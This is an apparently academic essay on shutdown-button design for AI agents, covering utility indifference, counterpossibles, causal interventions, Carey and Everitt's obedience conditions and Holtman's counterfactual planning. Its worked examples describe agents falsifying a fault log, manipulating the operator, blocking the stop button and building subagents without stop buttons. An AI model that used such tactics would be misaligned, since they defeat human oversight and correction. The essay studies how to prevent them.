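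The shutdown agent is part of the world, and its secret forecast is a physical state of its memory. Rummens and Cuypers doubt that any forecast inside the world can be completely isolated from what it predicts, since gravity alone connects everything. They add that the connection is often too weak to matter, as when astronomers calculate Jupiter's position. The same is largely true of a forecast that the operator can neither see nor reproduce.

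Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, objects that this account leaves out the case of a predictor that predicts itself. Takács follows Karl Popper in arguing that once a forecast influences the person it is about, her behaviour depends on the predictor's, so the predictor would have to forecast its own behaviour, which Takács considers impossible. Ismael holds that self-prediction is trivially easy, because one does it by deciding. The shutdown agent does not need to settle this, because its announcement is one of its own actions and it knows how the operator responds to each announcement.

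Ismael rejects the first of the five claims, arguing that nothing inside a deterministic world could have enough information to be certain of a future event. In a world that obeys Newton's laws, even everything that has happened up to some moment doesn't settle whether a given event happens a split second later, because some further body might be exerting a force on it. To rule that out, the predictor would need to know that its list of events is complete, and it can't learn that by adding events to the list. Relativity strengthens the argument, because by the time the operator decides, signals may have reached her from places so far away that nothing from them could have reached the agent when it made its forecast.

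Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that the paradox requires no such limit on knowledge because the story is incoherent, like the sentence "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you hear this you will choose not to". Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that the situation is logically impossible but still wants an explanation, much as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true. He also warns against explaining it by measurement errors that grow over time. Someone could build the defiant device so that small errors make no difference, for example if it turns on the green light whenever a lever is within a certain range. A predictor with imperfect measurements could then know what the device will do.

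An operator with a simple rule is like that lever. The agent can forecast her press without knowing the position of every particle in her brain. Even if Ismael is right that some chance of a surprise always remains, such as a fire alarm going off as she reaches for the button, that chance helps the correction no more than sticking buttons did. A world model made of the six equations in the worked example doesn't include such surprises, so it still rules out "not pressed".

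Real people are still far from this predictable, at least in psychological experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. When tested on participants it hadn't seen, Centaur gave their actual choices a probability of about 64% (geometric mean), against 57% for models that psychologists had built for the particular tasks (average negative log-likelihoods of 0.44 and 0.56). Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took four tasks on which Centaur did especially well and replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the participants' own choices,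 it still beat those models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies partly on statistical cues, which could include people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. Such a model may predict an operator's ordinary decisions well and still be a poor guide to $f$ for inputs she has never had.

### Before the computation finishes

Even an agent that has a complete description of $f$ and knows the input $x$ needs time to compute $f(x)$. Standard probability theory ignores this time and assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from what one knows, so an ideal reasoner would be certain of $f(x)$ from the start. A real agent may well be unsure, as people are about a long multiplication they haven't done yet. Demski and Garrabrant list as an open problem how to assign probabilities in this state, which is called *logical uncertainty*.

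Suppose some good method exists, and the operator and the deputy now follow a long rulebook instead of a one-line rule. The agent has read only part of the rulebook, but it knows that both of them use it and that the log shows a fault. It assigns a probability of 90% to $f(1) = 1$ and 10% to $f(1) = 0$. Both decisions are now possible, so nothing requires dividing by zero. If the operator doesn't press, then $f(1) = 0$, so the deputy doesn't press either, and both the faulty agent and the second site keep running. That outcome is worth 8, so the correction is $8 - 4 = +4$.

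But 2 of those 8 points come from the second site, where her decision has no effect. The agent counts them because, if it saw her leave the button alone, it would learn what is in the rulebook and therefore what the deputy will do. The expectation is based on what the agent would learn from her decision, so it is 2 points higher than what her decision would bring about.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show that an agent can lose a lot of money by confusing what its decision implies with what it would bring about, even when every probability is well defined. In their example, an artificial agent that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. She sends the agent a message asking for $100 million only if there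 is no scandal and it will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. When the message arrives, paying implies no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing implies a scandal and a loss of $150 million. An agent that goes by conditional expectations therefore pays, although paying doesn't prevent a scandal. The researcher can thus collect the money whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always.

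The conditional expectation also changes as the agent computes. Suppose the agent allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that it misread the log and there is no fault, in which case nobody presses and it gets 10. While it still gives a 10% chance to $f(1) = 0$, this possibility barely affects the value of "not pressed", which is about 8.02. Then it finishes the rulebook and finds that $f(1) = 1$. Now the operator will not press only if there is no fault, so the value rises to 10 and the correction goes from about $+4$ to $+6$, even though the operator, her rule and the machine have not changed.

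Soares and Fallenstein give an example involving an agent's own actions. Their agent is almost certain to take the worse of two actions, and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the better action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a considerable sum to be reset, so it may rate the better action as the worse one. The more an agent knows about a decision, the stranger the remaining ways the decision could go differently, and the agent's expectation of what would follow from a different decision describes those strange cases.

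Designers could keep the agent uncertain on purpose, though Soares and Fallenstein find induced uncertainty about an agent's own actions unsatisfactory. If the designers don't do this, the agent can recheck the log, and once it is sure that it read the log correctly, the expectation is undefined again.

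## In what sense the other decision is impossible

The agent's certainty that the operator will press the button doesn't make it impossible for her not to press it. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives the example "If thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished." Nobody can doubt that thinking has occurred, but the universe could have stayed lifeless. There would then have been no science, so the sentence is an ordinary false counterfactual.

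### Physical and logical impossibility

Someone who says that the operator can't decide otherwise may mean that it is *physically impossible* for her not to press, because the past and the laws of nature together guarantee that she presses. Or they may mean that it is *logically impossible*, in a broad sense that includes mathematics, for a fixed function $f$ with $f(1) = 1$ to also have $f(1) = 0$.

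The physical claim is about a combination. With $\Box$ for "necessarily", it is

$$\Box(\text{this past and these laws} \to \text{she presses}),$$

from which $\Box(\text{she presses})$ does not follow. If there had been no fault, the same equations would have given $D = 0$. If the laws had briefly failed inside her brain, she might have left the button alone despite the fault. Philosophers disagree about which of these to suppose, but neither involves a contradiction.

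A *counterpossible* is a counterfactual whose antecedent is impossible. Kocurek's survey *Counterpossibles* sets aside conditionals such as "If something had travelled faster than light", because breaking a law of nature doesn't raise the same puzzle. Counterfactuals are also compatible with determinism. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) points out that Pearl restricts his theory to deterministic domains partly because he thinks counterfactuals can't be defined without determinism.

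The equation $f(1) = 0$, by contrast, could not have been true. In the worked example, $f$ is a table with two entries, and no change to the past or to the laws of physics would alter them, because a table that sends 1 to 0 is a different table from $f$.

An example about a computer program shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of impossibility. In the example, which Kocurek's survey credits to the philosopher David Vander Laan, a graduate student writes a program that looks for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the program has nothing to find, but the computer could still malfunction and print the word. Yet many people reject the sentence "If this program were to print 'Contradiction!', arithmetic would be consistent", presumably because they assume that the computer would be working.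 It is possible for the program to print the word, but on a working computer it would do so only if arithmetic were inconsistent.

The same thing can happen with the operator. Her not pressing, $D = 0$, conflicts with three facts taken together:

$$D = f(L), \qquad L = 1, \qquad f(1) = 1.$$

We can give up the first by supposing that her brain did something other than compute $f$, or the second by supposing that the log was clean. Both suppositions are possible. We have to give up the third only if we keep the first two, and then "had she not pressed" becomes a counterpossible.

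### Which function "her decision function" names

Suppose the combination of a safe is 4071. The sentence "The combination could have been even" has two readings. On the *de dicto* reading, "the combination" stands for whichever number opens the safe in the situation we are imagining, so the sentence is true, because the owner could have chosen an even number. On the *de re* reading, it stands for the number that actually opens the safe, so the sentence is false, because 4071 couldn't have been even.

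"Her decision function" has the same two readings. Kocurek draws the distinction in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* for functional decision theory, under which an agent should consider what would happen if its decision algorithm returned a different choice. Critics object that this requires reasoning about a mathematical impossibility. Kocurek replies that this is true only on the de re reading. On the de dicto reading, the antecedent is possible because the agent could have had a different algorithm.

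The operator's function has one yes-or-no input and one yes-or-no output, so it could be any of four: press if there is a fault, press if there isn't, always press, or never press. Under two of these, "press if there isn't" and "never press", she doesn't press the button when the log shows a fault. The de dicto supposition is that she has one of these two functions, but it doesn't specify which one, or whether the deputy has it too. Under the de re supposition, she still has $f$, but $f$ returns a different output.

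In the worked example, $f$ appears in the equations as a constant, so there is no variable for the operator's function. To ask the de dicto question, the agent would need a seventh line giving the operator's rule, which could then vary.

### Whether a brain scan removes the difference

The two readings come to the same thing under a condition that Kocurek calls *Counterfactual Robustness*. Let $\delta$ be the algorithm an agent actually uses and $\hat\delta$ whichever algorithm it uses in the situation under consideration. Write $P(B \,\|\, A)$ for the probability of $B$ on the supposition that $A$ were true, with a double bar to distinguish it from the probability after learning $A$. For an action $a$, the condition is

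$$P(\hat\delta = \delta \,\|\, \hat\delta \text{ ranks } a \text{ first}) = P(\hat\delta = \delta \,\|\, \delta \text{ ranks } a \text{ first}) = 1.$$

The agent can suppose that its algorithm, whatever that is, ranks $a$ first, or it can suppose that $\delta$ ranks $a$ first. Under either supposition, it is certain that its algorithm would still be $\delta$, so each supposition guarantees the other. Given some modest assumptions about supposing, it follows that every outcome has the same probability under both.

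Kocurek argues that people rarely meet this condition, since they can't observe how they make decisions and don't know which function describes the process. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who has learned their algorithm from years of therapy or invasive brain scans. He also thinks the condition may suit artificial agents that can read their own source code.

A shutdown agent with a complete scan of the operator's brain knows her function at least as well as any of these people know theirs. Putting $\hat f$ for whichever function she has, the scan establishes that $P(\hat f = f) = 1$. But Counterfactual Robustness concerns what the agent should believe under a supposition:

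$$P(\hat f = f \,\|\, \hat f(1) = 0) = P(\hat f = f \,\|\, f(1) = 0) = 1.$$

The scan gives some support to the right-hand probability. If the agent supposes that $f$ itself returns 0, it has no reason to suppose that the operator's brain is different too, so she still has $f$. The left-hand probability is harder to defend, because in every possible situation where her function returns 0 for a fault, her function isn't $f$. The scan shows the agent which connections in her brain would have to differ. Similarly, someone who has read 4071 off a lock can imagine an even combination, but it would be a different number, and they would be just as sure of the actual one.

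The left-hand probability reaches 1 only if the agent passes over all these possible situations and considers an impossible one. Kocurek notes that this violates *Strangeness of Impossibility*, the principle that no impossible situation is as close to the actual world as any possible one. Some philosophers reject the principle, and the program that prints "Contradiction!" is one proposed counterexample. Still, certainty about the operator's function isn't enough for Counterfactual Robustness. An agent deciding what its own algorithm should return may have reason to treat the algorithm as given, but the shutdown agent isn't choosing on the operator's behalf. Designers who want it to evaluate the de re question have to specify that.

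### Why all counterpossibles might be true

On the standard theory, "if $A$ were so, $B$ would be so" is true when $B$ holds in all the closest possible worlds where $A$ holds. If $A$ is impossible, there are no such worlds, so this condition is trivially met whatever $B$ is. Every counterpossible (a conditional of this kind with an impossible $A$) is therefore true, a view known as *vacuism*. Kocurek's survey quotes David Lewis, one of the theory's founders, as saying "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

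Williamson's simplest argument for vacuism has two premises. Write $A > B$ for the counterfactual. If $A$ could not hold without $B$, then $A$ would not hold without $B$:

$$\Box(A \to B) \to (A > B).$$

If $A$ is impossible, it can't hold without $B$, so $A > B$ is true for every $B$.

Vacuism has results that sound wrong. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible. If he had done it in secret, would sick children in the mountains of South America have cared? Most people say no, but under vacuism both answers are true. Williamson blames a rule of thumb. We imagine the antecedent, find that the children don't care, and reject the claim that they would have cared, without checking whether the antecedent is possible. "Every golden mountain is a valley" is true, because there are no golden mountains, but it sounds false for a similar reason.

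In *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, Torza (2026) defends the heuristic without giving up vacuism, the view that all counterpossibles are true. If we suppose that a figure is a round square, we accept both that it is round and that it is square. Torza concludes that we reject inconsistent pairs of statements only when the supposition is itself consistent, so supposing the antecedent needn't lead us to deny any true counterpossible.

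Survey evidence doesn't settle the dispute. *Counterpossibles in science* (2023) found no relationship between whether participants thought an antecedent possible and whether they judged the counterfactual true. That fits the view that some counterpossibles are false, but people using Williamson's rule of thumb would also ignore whether the antecedent is possible.

Williamson's best evidence comes from proofs by contradiction, such as the proof that there is no largest prime. If $p$ were the largest prime, $p! + 1$ would be prime, because no number from 2 to $p$ divides it. If $p$ were the largest prime, $p! + 1$ would also be composite, because it is larger than $p$. Both conditionals are counterpossibles, and mathematicians need both. A theory that lets arithmetic fail whenever we suppose something arithmetically impossible might make them false. Opponents of vacuism reply that mathematicians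 giving such a proof hold the rest of mathematics fixed, but other speakers needn't. Williamson answers that the conditionals should then sound false in some other setting, and that it is hard to find one where they do.

The other side has a comparable case in computer science. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but if one could, some other undecidable problems would become decidable too. According to Kocurek's survey, Matthias Jenny argues that this notion of relative computability is counterfactual. If all counterpossibles were true, the notion would be useless, because every undecidable problem would be decidable relative to every other.

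### Why an agent can't use them

Suppose the shutdown agent asks what it would get if $f(1)$ were 0. If vacuism is correct, it would get 3, but it would also get 8 and also a million. The actual outcome is worth 4, so the correction for utility indifference is $-1$, $+4$ and $+999{,}996$. As before, the agent falsifies the log if it picks 3, but not if it picks a million. Nothing about the operator or the machine favours one figure over another. Treating all counterpossibles as false would be no better, because the agent would then have no figure at all.

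Probabilities don't help when the other decision is impossible. Williamson points out that if $A$ holds nowhere in a space of possibilities, then $B$ and its negation both get probability 1 given $A$, which breaks the rule that the two add up to 1. Given the other decision, the agent would have probability 1 of getting 8 and also probability 1 of not getting it.

An agent can go wrong in a similar way without any counterpossibles. In logic, a plain "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take 5 or 10 and chooses by searching for proofs of what it will get in each case. It may prove that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 0. It then takes 5, and the statement about 10 is true because the agent didn't take 10. Because it takes 5, it also never sees evidence against that statement. Uncertainty doesn't reliably prevent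 this, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still make the same mistake in the cases where it does.

None of this refutes vacuism. Williamson separates whether a conditional is true from whether anyone has grounds to assert or rely on it, and a vacuist can consistently tell engineers not to build agents that act on counterpossibles. But the agent needs a rule that assigns one payoff to each supposition, and truth in the vacuist's sense can't provide one, because every counterpossible is true whatever payoff it names.

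### Accounts that let some counterpossibles be false

The most common alternative adds impossible worlds to the standard theory. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French et al., 2017) gives a simple version. The usual logic holds at possible worlds, while at impossible worlds each sentence is directly assigned true or false, even if the results are inconsistent. Then $A > B$ is true if $B$ holds at every world where $A$ holds and that otherwise matches ours in relevant respects. If $A$ is impossible and $B$ is false at the only such world, the counterpossible is false.

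This removes the triviality but doesn't settle the agent's payoff. In one impossible world, $f(1) = 0$ and neither the operator nor the deputy presses, so the agent gets 8. In another, the deputy presses anyway, and the agent gets 6. In a third, both press, and the agent gets 4. Berto and colleagues deny that two names for the same thing can always replace each other inside a counterfactual. If the Morning Star were not the Evening Star, astronomy would be badly mistaken, but it doesn't follow that astronomy would be mistaken if the Morning Star were not the Morning Star. If they are right, then even though the deputy's function is the operator's function, it doesn't follow that whatever happens to one would happen to the other. The agent's payoff therefore depends on which impossible worlds we count as similar to ours.

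Causal models can make that choice explicit. *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley 2017) puts mathematical facts into structural equations as variables, although those facts couldn't have been different. It holds some facts fixed, changes one (which it calls "twiddling") and follows the effects. The main example is cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. Because 13 is prime, a 13-year cicada meets only predators with cycles of 1 or 13 years, while a 14-year cicada would meet those with cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years. The model is supposed to show what would happen to this advantage if 13 weren't prime. For the operator, the new variable would be the value of $f(1)$, with arrows to her decision and the deputy's.

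Williamson argues that changes of this kind lead to absurd conclusions. If $5 + 7$ were 13, then, since it is 12, 12 would equal 13. Subtracting 12 from both sides would make 0 equal to 1, so someone with no right answers on a test would have one. Similarly, if we keep the formula $f(x) = x$ from the worked example and suppose that $f(1) = 0$, then $1 = 0$, and having a fault is the same as not having one. Baron and colleagues reply that the argument keeps too much fixed. If John had worn his blue jacket instead of his green one, blue wouldn't have been green, because he wouldn't have been wearing the green one. Likewise, the agent has to give up the formula $f(x) = x$ along with the value. *Counter Countermathematical Explanations* objects that in mathematics, unlike in the choice of a jacket, there is no clear way to avoid the contradiction.

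The changed function may also no longer be $f$. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* argues that altering a fact about a number alters the structure of the numbers, so that the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers. Baron and colleagues answer that 17 would still come between 16 and 18 even if it weren't prime, and that we can in any case stipulate which number we mean. Because $f$ is a table with only two entries, it would keep fewer of its properties than 17 would. Only its other entry and the fact that the operator and the deputy both compute it would remain.

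A third approach changes what words mean. "If Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would be planets too" is true if we imagine astronomers using a looser definition, and false if we imagine Pluto growing. Kocurek and Jerzak's *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* explains counterfactuals about logic this way, by reinterpreting words such as "not". Kocurek applies the same idea to probabilities. An agent that supposes a contradiction may give probability 1 to both a sentence and its negation in its own reinterpreted language, but the probabilities still obey the usual rules in the theorist's language, where "not" keeps its ordinary meaning. He admits that the reasonable reinterpretations depend on context. Baron and colleagues deny that suppositions about mathematics are about language. When we ask what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and what would follow if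 it were false, we mean the same hypothesis both times, even though one of the suppositions is impossible.

In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, Huang and Wen (2026) distinguish between kinds of impossibility. Their logic has an outer region of worlds where no logical law has to hold and an inner region where classical logic holds. Some inner worlds are impossible for other reasons, such as a world where gold has atomic number 50. One can still reason that gold would be a metal there. In the stronger of their two systems, every antecedent selects at least one world, so no counterpossible is true merely because its antecedent selects none. If $A$ is logically consistent, $A > B$ and $A > \text{not-}B$ can't both be true.

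That would stop the agent from concluding both that it would get 8 and that it wouldn't. The smallest units in Huang and Wen's formal language are whole propositions, so a modeller could put "$f(1) = 0$" in the inner region with the strange gold. But a world where the deputy ignores $f$ is just as consistent in that language as one where he follows it, and the logic gives no way to choose between them, so the designer still has to say what stays fixed.

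### Five changes

The designer can also avoid counterpossibles by changing something else. There are five places to make the change, starting at the button and working back:

1. Change the button. The operator decides to press, but the button stays up. This replaces $B := D$ with $B = 0$.
2. Change the decision. The log shows a fault and the operator's rule tells her to press, but she decides not to. This replaces $D := f(L)$ with $D = 0$.
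3. Change the input. She applies $f$ as usual, but to a clean log, either because there is no fault or because the log is wrong. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) defines counterfactual reasoning about computer programs in this way: keep the program and look for a different input that produces the desired behaviour.
4. Change the function. She reads the same log but follows another rule, such as never pressing.
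5. Change the function's output at that input. She reads the same log and still computes $f$, but $f(1)$ is 0. Of the five, only this one is logically impossible.

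## Overwriting the decision in a causal model

The most direct way to make "had she not pressed" true in a causal model is to replace the equation that makes her press. Each equation describes a separate mechanism, so one can change while the others stay the same. Pearl turned this idea into a procedure that gives an answer even when the original equations rule out the supposed event.

### Three steps

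1. *Abduction*: use everything known about the actual situation to work out the background variables.
2. *Action*: delete the equation for the variable in the antecedent and give that variable the supposed value. This is an *intervention*, written $do(D = 0)$.
3. *Prediction*: keep the background variables from the first step and recompute everything else.

In the worked example, the agent has read a log that shows a fault, so $F = 1$. The second step replaces $D := f(L)$ with $D = 0$. Recomputing gives $L = 1$, $D' = f(1) = 1$, $B = 0$ and $C = 0$. The agent keeps running with its fault, the second site stops, and the agent gets 6. Armstrong's correction would then be $6 - 4 = +2$.

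The deputy still presses his button, because his equation doesn't include the operator's decision. Making her not press gives no evidence about him, although learning that she wouldn't press would have.

If the agent is unsure about the background variables, it averages over them. Let $e$ be its evidence, $u$ a setting of the background variables, and $U_{D=0}(u)$ the payoff that the changed equations give for $u$. Then

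$$\mathbb{E}[U_{D=0} \mid e] = \sum_u P(u \mid e)\, U_{D=0}(u).$$

The calculation divides only by $P(e)$, which isn't zero because $e$ has happened. It doesn't use the probability of $D = 0$ under the original equations. In a deterministic model whose background variables the agent knows, the sum has a single term.

The procedure also removes the trouble with limits, where the answer depended on the ratio of $s$, the chance of a stuck button, to $c$, the chance of a misread log. Under $do(D = 0)$ the button stays up anyway, so it doesn't matter whether it sticks. A clean log still means a payoff of 10, and the average is

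$$6(1 - c) + 10c = 6 + 4c.$$

This goes to 6 as $c$ shrinks, whatever $s$ does.

Sjölander describes a property called *consistency*, which links these suppositions to the actual world. Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else, so under $do(D = 1)$ the agent gets 4, just as it does without any intervention.

### Where to cut

We have to specify which equation the procedure deletes. If we overwrite the button instead of the decision, $B := D$ becomes $B = 0$. The operator then cuts the power, as they would if the button were stuck, and the agent gets 3.

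The choice affects both the agent's behavior and the size of its compensation. Suppose again that the agent can make the log look clean without giving anything up, and that it judges each option by what would happen under the intervention.

| Intervention | Log left alone | Log falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Button up, $do(B = 0)$ | 3 | 8 |
| Operator doesn't decide to press, $do(D = 0)$ | 6 | 8 |
| Neither decides to press, $do(D = 0, D' = 0)$ | 8 | 8 |

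If the designers overwrite only the button, the agent gains 5 by falsifying the log. The operator accounts for 3 of this, because she no longer wants to press and so has no reason to cut the power, and the deputy accounts for the other 2. Overwriting the operator's decision removes the 3, since changing the log can no longer change what she decides. The agent still falsifies the log to fool the deputy and gain the remaining 2. It becomes indifferent only when the designers overwrite the deputy's decision as well. (Setting his decision to 1 would also work, with 6 in both columns.) The designers would have to do the same for everybody who reads the log and whose reaction matters to the agent.

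The variable $D$ also combines several steps in the operator's decision. A finer model would have her read the log, remember that it showed a fault, recall her rule, form an intention and move her hand. If the intervention sets the movement of her hand but leaves her intention unchanged, she means to press and finds that she hasn't. She will probably suspect a malfunction and cut the power, which gives 3 again.

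If the cut falls between the memory and the intention, she remembers the fault, knows the rule, and has no intention of pressing. But if she reconsiders every minute, the equations determine her intention again a minute later, so she presses, and the intervention has only delayed the shutdown. To get 6, the model has to overwrite her intention every minute for as long as the agent runs. If the deputy then calls to ask why she has left a faulty machine running, nothing she remembers will explain it. She might invent a reason, see a doctor or hand the button to a colleague. The model's prediction depends on equations that describe an operator whose intentions follow from her reasons, which is no longer true of her.

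Moving the cut back before the memory makes her story consistent, because she now believes that the log is clean. But this changes what led to her decision, as do the small miracles that some philosophers place shortly before an act. Designers cannot avoid the question by imitating the intervention physically, for example by choosing her action with a die roll, because that creates other problems.

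### Many brain states for one decision

Even if the designers have chosen to intervene on the decision, a detailed model of the operator's brain has no variable $D$ to set. It has a very large number of neurons, and many different patterns of activity amount to "decides not to press". In the short model the designers can simply set $D$ to 0, but in the detailed model someone has to choose which of these patterns to impose.

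Research on *causal abstraction* studies when a coarse causal model gives the same answers as a detailed one. One function, $\tau$, translates detailed states into coarse states, and another, $\omega$, translates detailed interventions into coarse ones. According to *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), an exact abstraction requires that intervening and then summarising give the same result as summarising and then intervening. Writing $M_L$ for the detailed model, $M_H$ for the coarse one and a superscript for an intervention, the requirement is

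$$\tau\big(M_L^{\,i}\big) = M_H^{\,\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i.$$

Whether a coarse model is a sensible abstraction of a detailed one depends on which interventions are allowed. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) has an example in which the detailed model contains an object's velocity, height and mass, and the coarse model contains its energy. The coarse model is a sensible abstraction only if the modeller forbids interventions that set the mass. A coarse model of the operator could also be right about what happens for every log she might read, yet wrong about what happens when something overwrites her intention.

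Going from coarse to detailed is harder, because one coarse intervention can stand for many detailed ones. For example, total cholesterol combines low-density and high-density lipoprotein, which affect health differently, so the effect of raising a patient's total cholesterol is undefined until someone specifies how it is raised. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines studied such *ambiguous manipulations* in 2004. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021), which uses the cholesterol example, requires the modeller to specify how each coarse intervention is carried out in detail, for instance through a particular set of diets. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) takes a similar approach to a climate model in which many detailed wind maps correspond to one value of a coarse wind variable. It puts a probability distribution over the maps, so a single coarse intervention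 leads to a range of possible temperatures.

The operator might fail to press in at least three ways, all of which count as $D = 0$:

- She thinks the log is mistaken and phones the deputy, who leaves his button up too. The agent gets 8.
- She gets distracted and forgets about the fault. The agent gets 6.
- She has stopped trusting the button and reaches for the mains switch. The agent gets 3.

The six-line model can't distinguish these, because her decision affects only the button and the check on the button. In a model that can, $do(D = 0)$ could be worth anything from 3 to 8. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) considers taking the lowest or the highest value, and rejects both as arbitrary and extreme, since hardly anyone asking the question would mean either. It instead uses a *soft intervention*, a distribution over the detailed interventions, and compares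 this with Pearl's treatment of interventions such as $do(X = x_1 \text{ or } X = x_2)$.

With equal weights, the three states average about 5.7. Weighting each state by how often it leads to a decision not to press would be more natural, but given the fault and her rule, the model assigns all three probability zero, so their relative frequencies are again zero divided by zero. Her record on other days doesn't help much, because on those days she left the button alone when nothing was wrong. The designers have to supply the weights themselves, or arrange her job so that all the ways of not pressing have the same consequences.

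### Requests that never come

The intervention is useful for a different purpose, which is to say what it means for an agent to obey. In the notation of Carey and Everitt, $H = 0$ means that the human asks for shutdown, $S = 0$ means that the agent and any subagents have shut down, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. They call an agent *obedient* if

$$P^\pi(S = 0 \mid do(H = 0)) = 1.$$

They also define a weaker condition, obedience *on distribution*:

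$$P^\pi(S \neq 0,\, H = 0) = 0.$$

The weaker condition requires only that the agent never keeps running after an actual request. Suppose the machine has no fault and the operator is certain not to ask for shutdown. Then the probability that she asks and the agent keeps running is zero, because the probability that she asks is zero. So every agent meets the weaker condition, including one that has cut the wire to its own shutdown button. That agent fails the stronger condition, because it keeps running in the model where an intervention makes her ask.

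Obedience doesn't help if the human never asks for shutdown when she should. Carey and Everitt therefore add two conditions. The human must be *vigilant*, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she expects to be better off with the agent stopped. The agent must be *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down leaves her with an expected utility of at least 0, so it can't escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it is cautious and obedient and keeps the human vigilant, and they prove that her expected utility with such an agent is at least 0. Because the agent stops whenever she expects that to be better, she does at least as well in expectation as she would by stopping it every time, and caution guarantees her at least 0 from that.

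Carey and Everitt justify the stronger version of obedience by asking whether the agent would still obey if the human changed her mind. They model this change by replacing both her utility function and the function that maps her observations to her requests, as when a user who disliked a chatbot comes to enjoy it and stops asking it to leave. A *non-obstructive* agent always does at least as well by her new values as shutting down would. They prove that an agent is non-obstructive for all such changes that keep her vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures her vigilance. Unlike an intervention that overwrites only her decision, these interventions also change her values, so they can give her a reason for what she does.

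To build such an agent, one could use an objective that Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor and call *causal indifference*. With $R^N$ for the normal reward and $R^S$ for the reward under shutdown, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[R^N \mid do(H = 1)] + \mathbb{E}^\pi[R^S \mid do(H = 0)].$$

The agent plans for both requests and ignores any effect it has on which one it gets. The result for ordinary utility indifference assumes that both requests have a positive probability under every policy, and the result for causal indifference drops that assumption. Unlike ordinary utility indifference, the second term also gives the agent a reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working and not to build subagents that would ignore it.

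But the result assumes that an agent with this objective will keep the human vigilant, and one of Carey and Everitt's examples shows that it may not. A human prefers shutdown half the time. If the agent leaves her alone, she asks for shutdown exactly when she prefers it. If the agent manipulates her, she fails to ask in half the cases where she prefers shutdown. The agent's normal reward is 1 for running plus a bonus $\gamma > 0$ for manipulating her.

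Under causal indifference, the agent chooses to manipulate the operator. With her request fixed at "carry on", manipulating her adds $\gamma$. With it fixed at "shut down", manipulating her doesn't affect how well the agent can obey. In reality, a quarter of the time she now wants shutdown but doesn't ask for it, and she loses 4 each time. Carey and Everitt put her expected utility at $-\tfrac14$, worse than the 0 she would get from shutting the agent down. Overwriting her request removes the agent's reason to influence it, but also hides the harm done when the agent manipulates her for another reason.

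The falsified log works the same way. With the operator's decision overwritten, the agent gains 2 by misleading the deputy. The agent does not account for the fact that the false log also stops the real operator from pressing.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm treats obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints and lets the agent pursue its reward only within them. This works by definition, but checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. They point out that anyone who had that function could instead tell the agent to maximise it.

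### Planning in an edited model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gives the agent two models. The agent learns the first from its real surroundings, and an edit specified by the designers turns the first into the second, the *planning world*. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and then performs it in the real one. Holtman illustrates the edit with a game of two dice, edited so that every side of the red die is a 6. He avoids the $do$ notation because he finds it unsuited to edits as complex as his.

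Pressing a stop button makes the agent do nothing from then on, but the agent plans with an edited causal model in which a press has no effect on it. An agent that foresees a press therefore expects to lose nothing by it and has no direct reason to prevent it.

This cut comes after both the decision and the button. The operator decides to press the button, as $f$ predicts, and does so, but pressing it has no effect on the machine. So the agent never has to consider a decision she doesn't make, and the difficulties about her brain don't arise. In the worked example, the agent would plan on getting 6, since the operator watches only the button and sees nothing wrong. If she also watched the machine, she would see it running after she pressed the button and might well cut the power. The agent would then have a reason to stop her from reaching the mains switch.

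Holtman discusses a similar problem in his second design, in which people can replace the agent's reward function through an input terminal. In his example, one action makes 10 paperclips, and another enters a new function that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ at the next step. An agent that scores each step by the function in the terminal at the time will enter the new function. With Holtman's edit, the agent scores all future steps by the function that is in the terminal now. It then gains nothing by entering the new function and loses the 10 paperclips it could have made. But the terminal doesn't work in the planning world, and in Holtman's earlier simulations the people there ended up attacking the agent, which had complicated effects on what it did in the real world.

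He lists other ways in which the agent could still interfere with its controls:

- It may plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and block access to the button first because the threats then work better. Holtman adds a rule that stops the agent when it expects to score suspiciously well, but a plan with a more modest expected score could get through.
- It may take the input terminal apart for scrap metal. He suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a closer supply of scrap.
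- It may have learned a wrong model, or damage a safety mechanism through a random action that it takes in order to learn.
- It may build a subagent without a stop button, which goes on running after the agent has stopped. He calls this problem unsolved.

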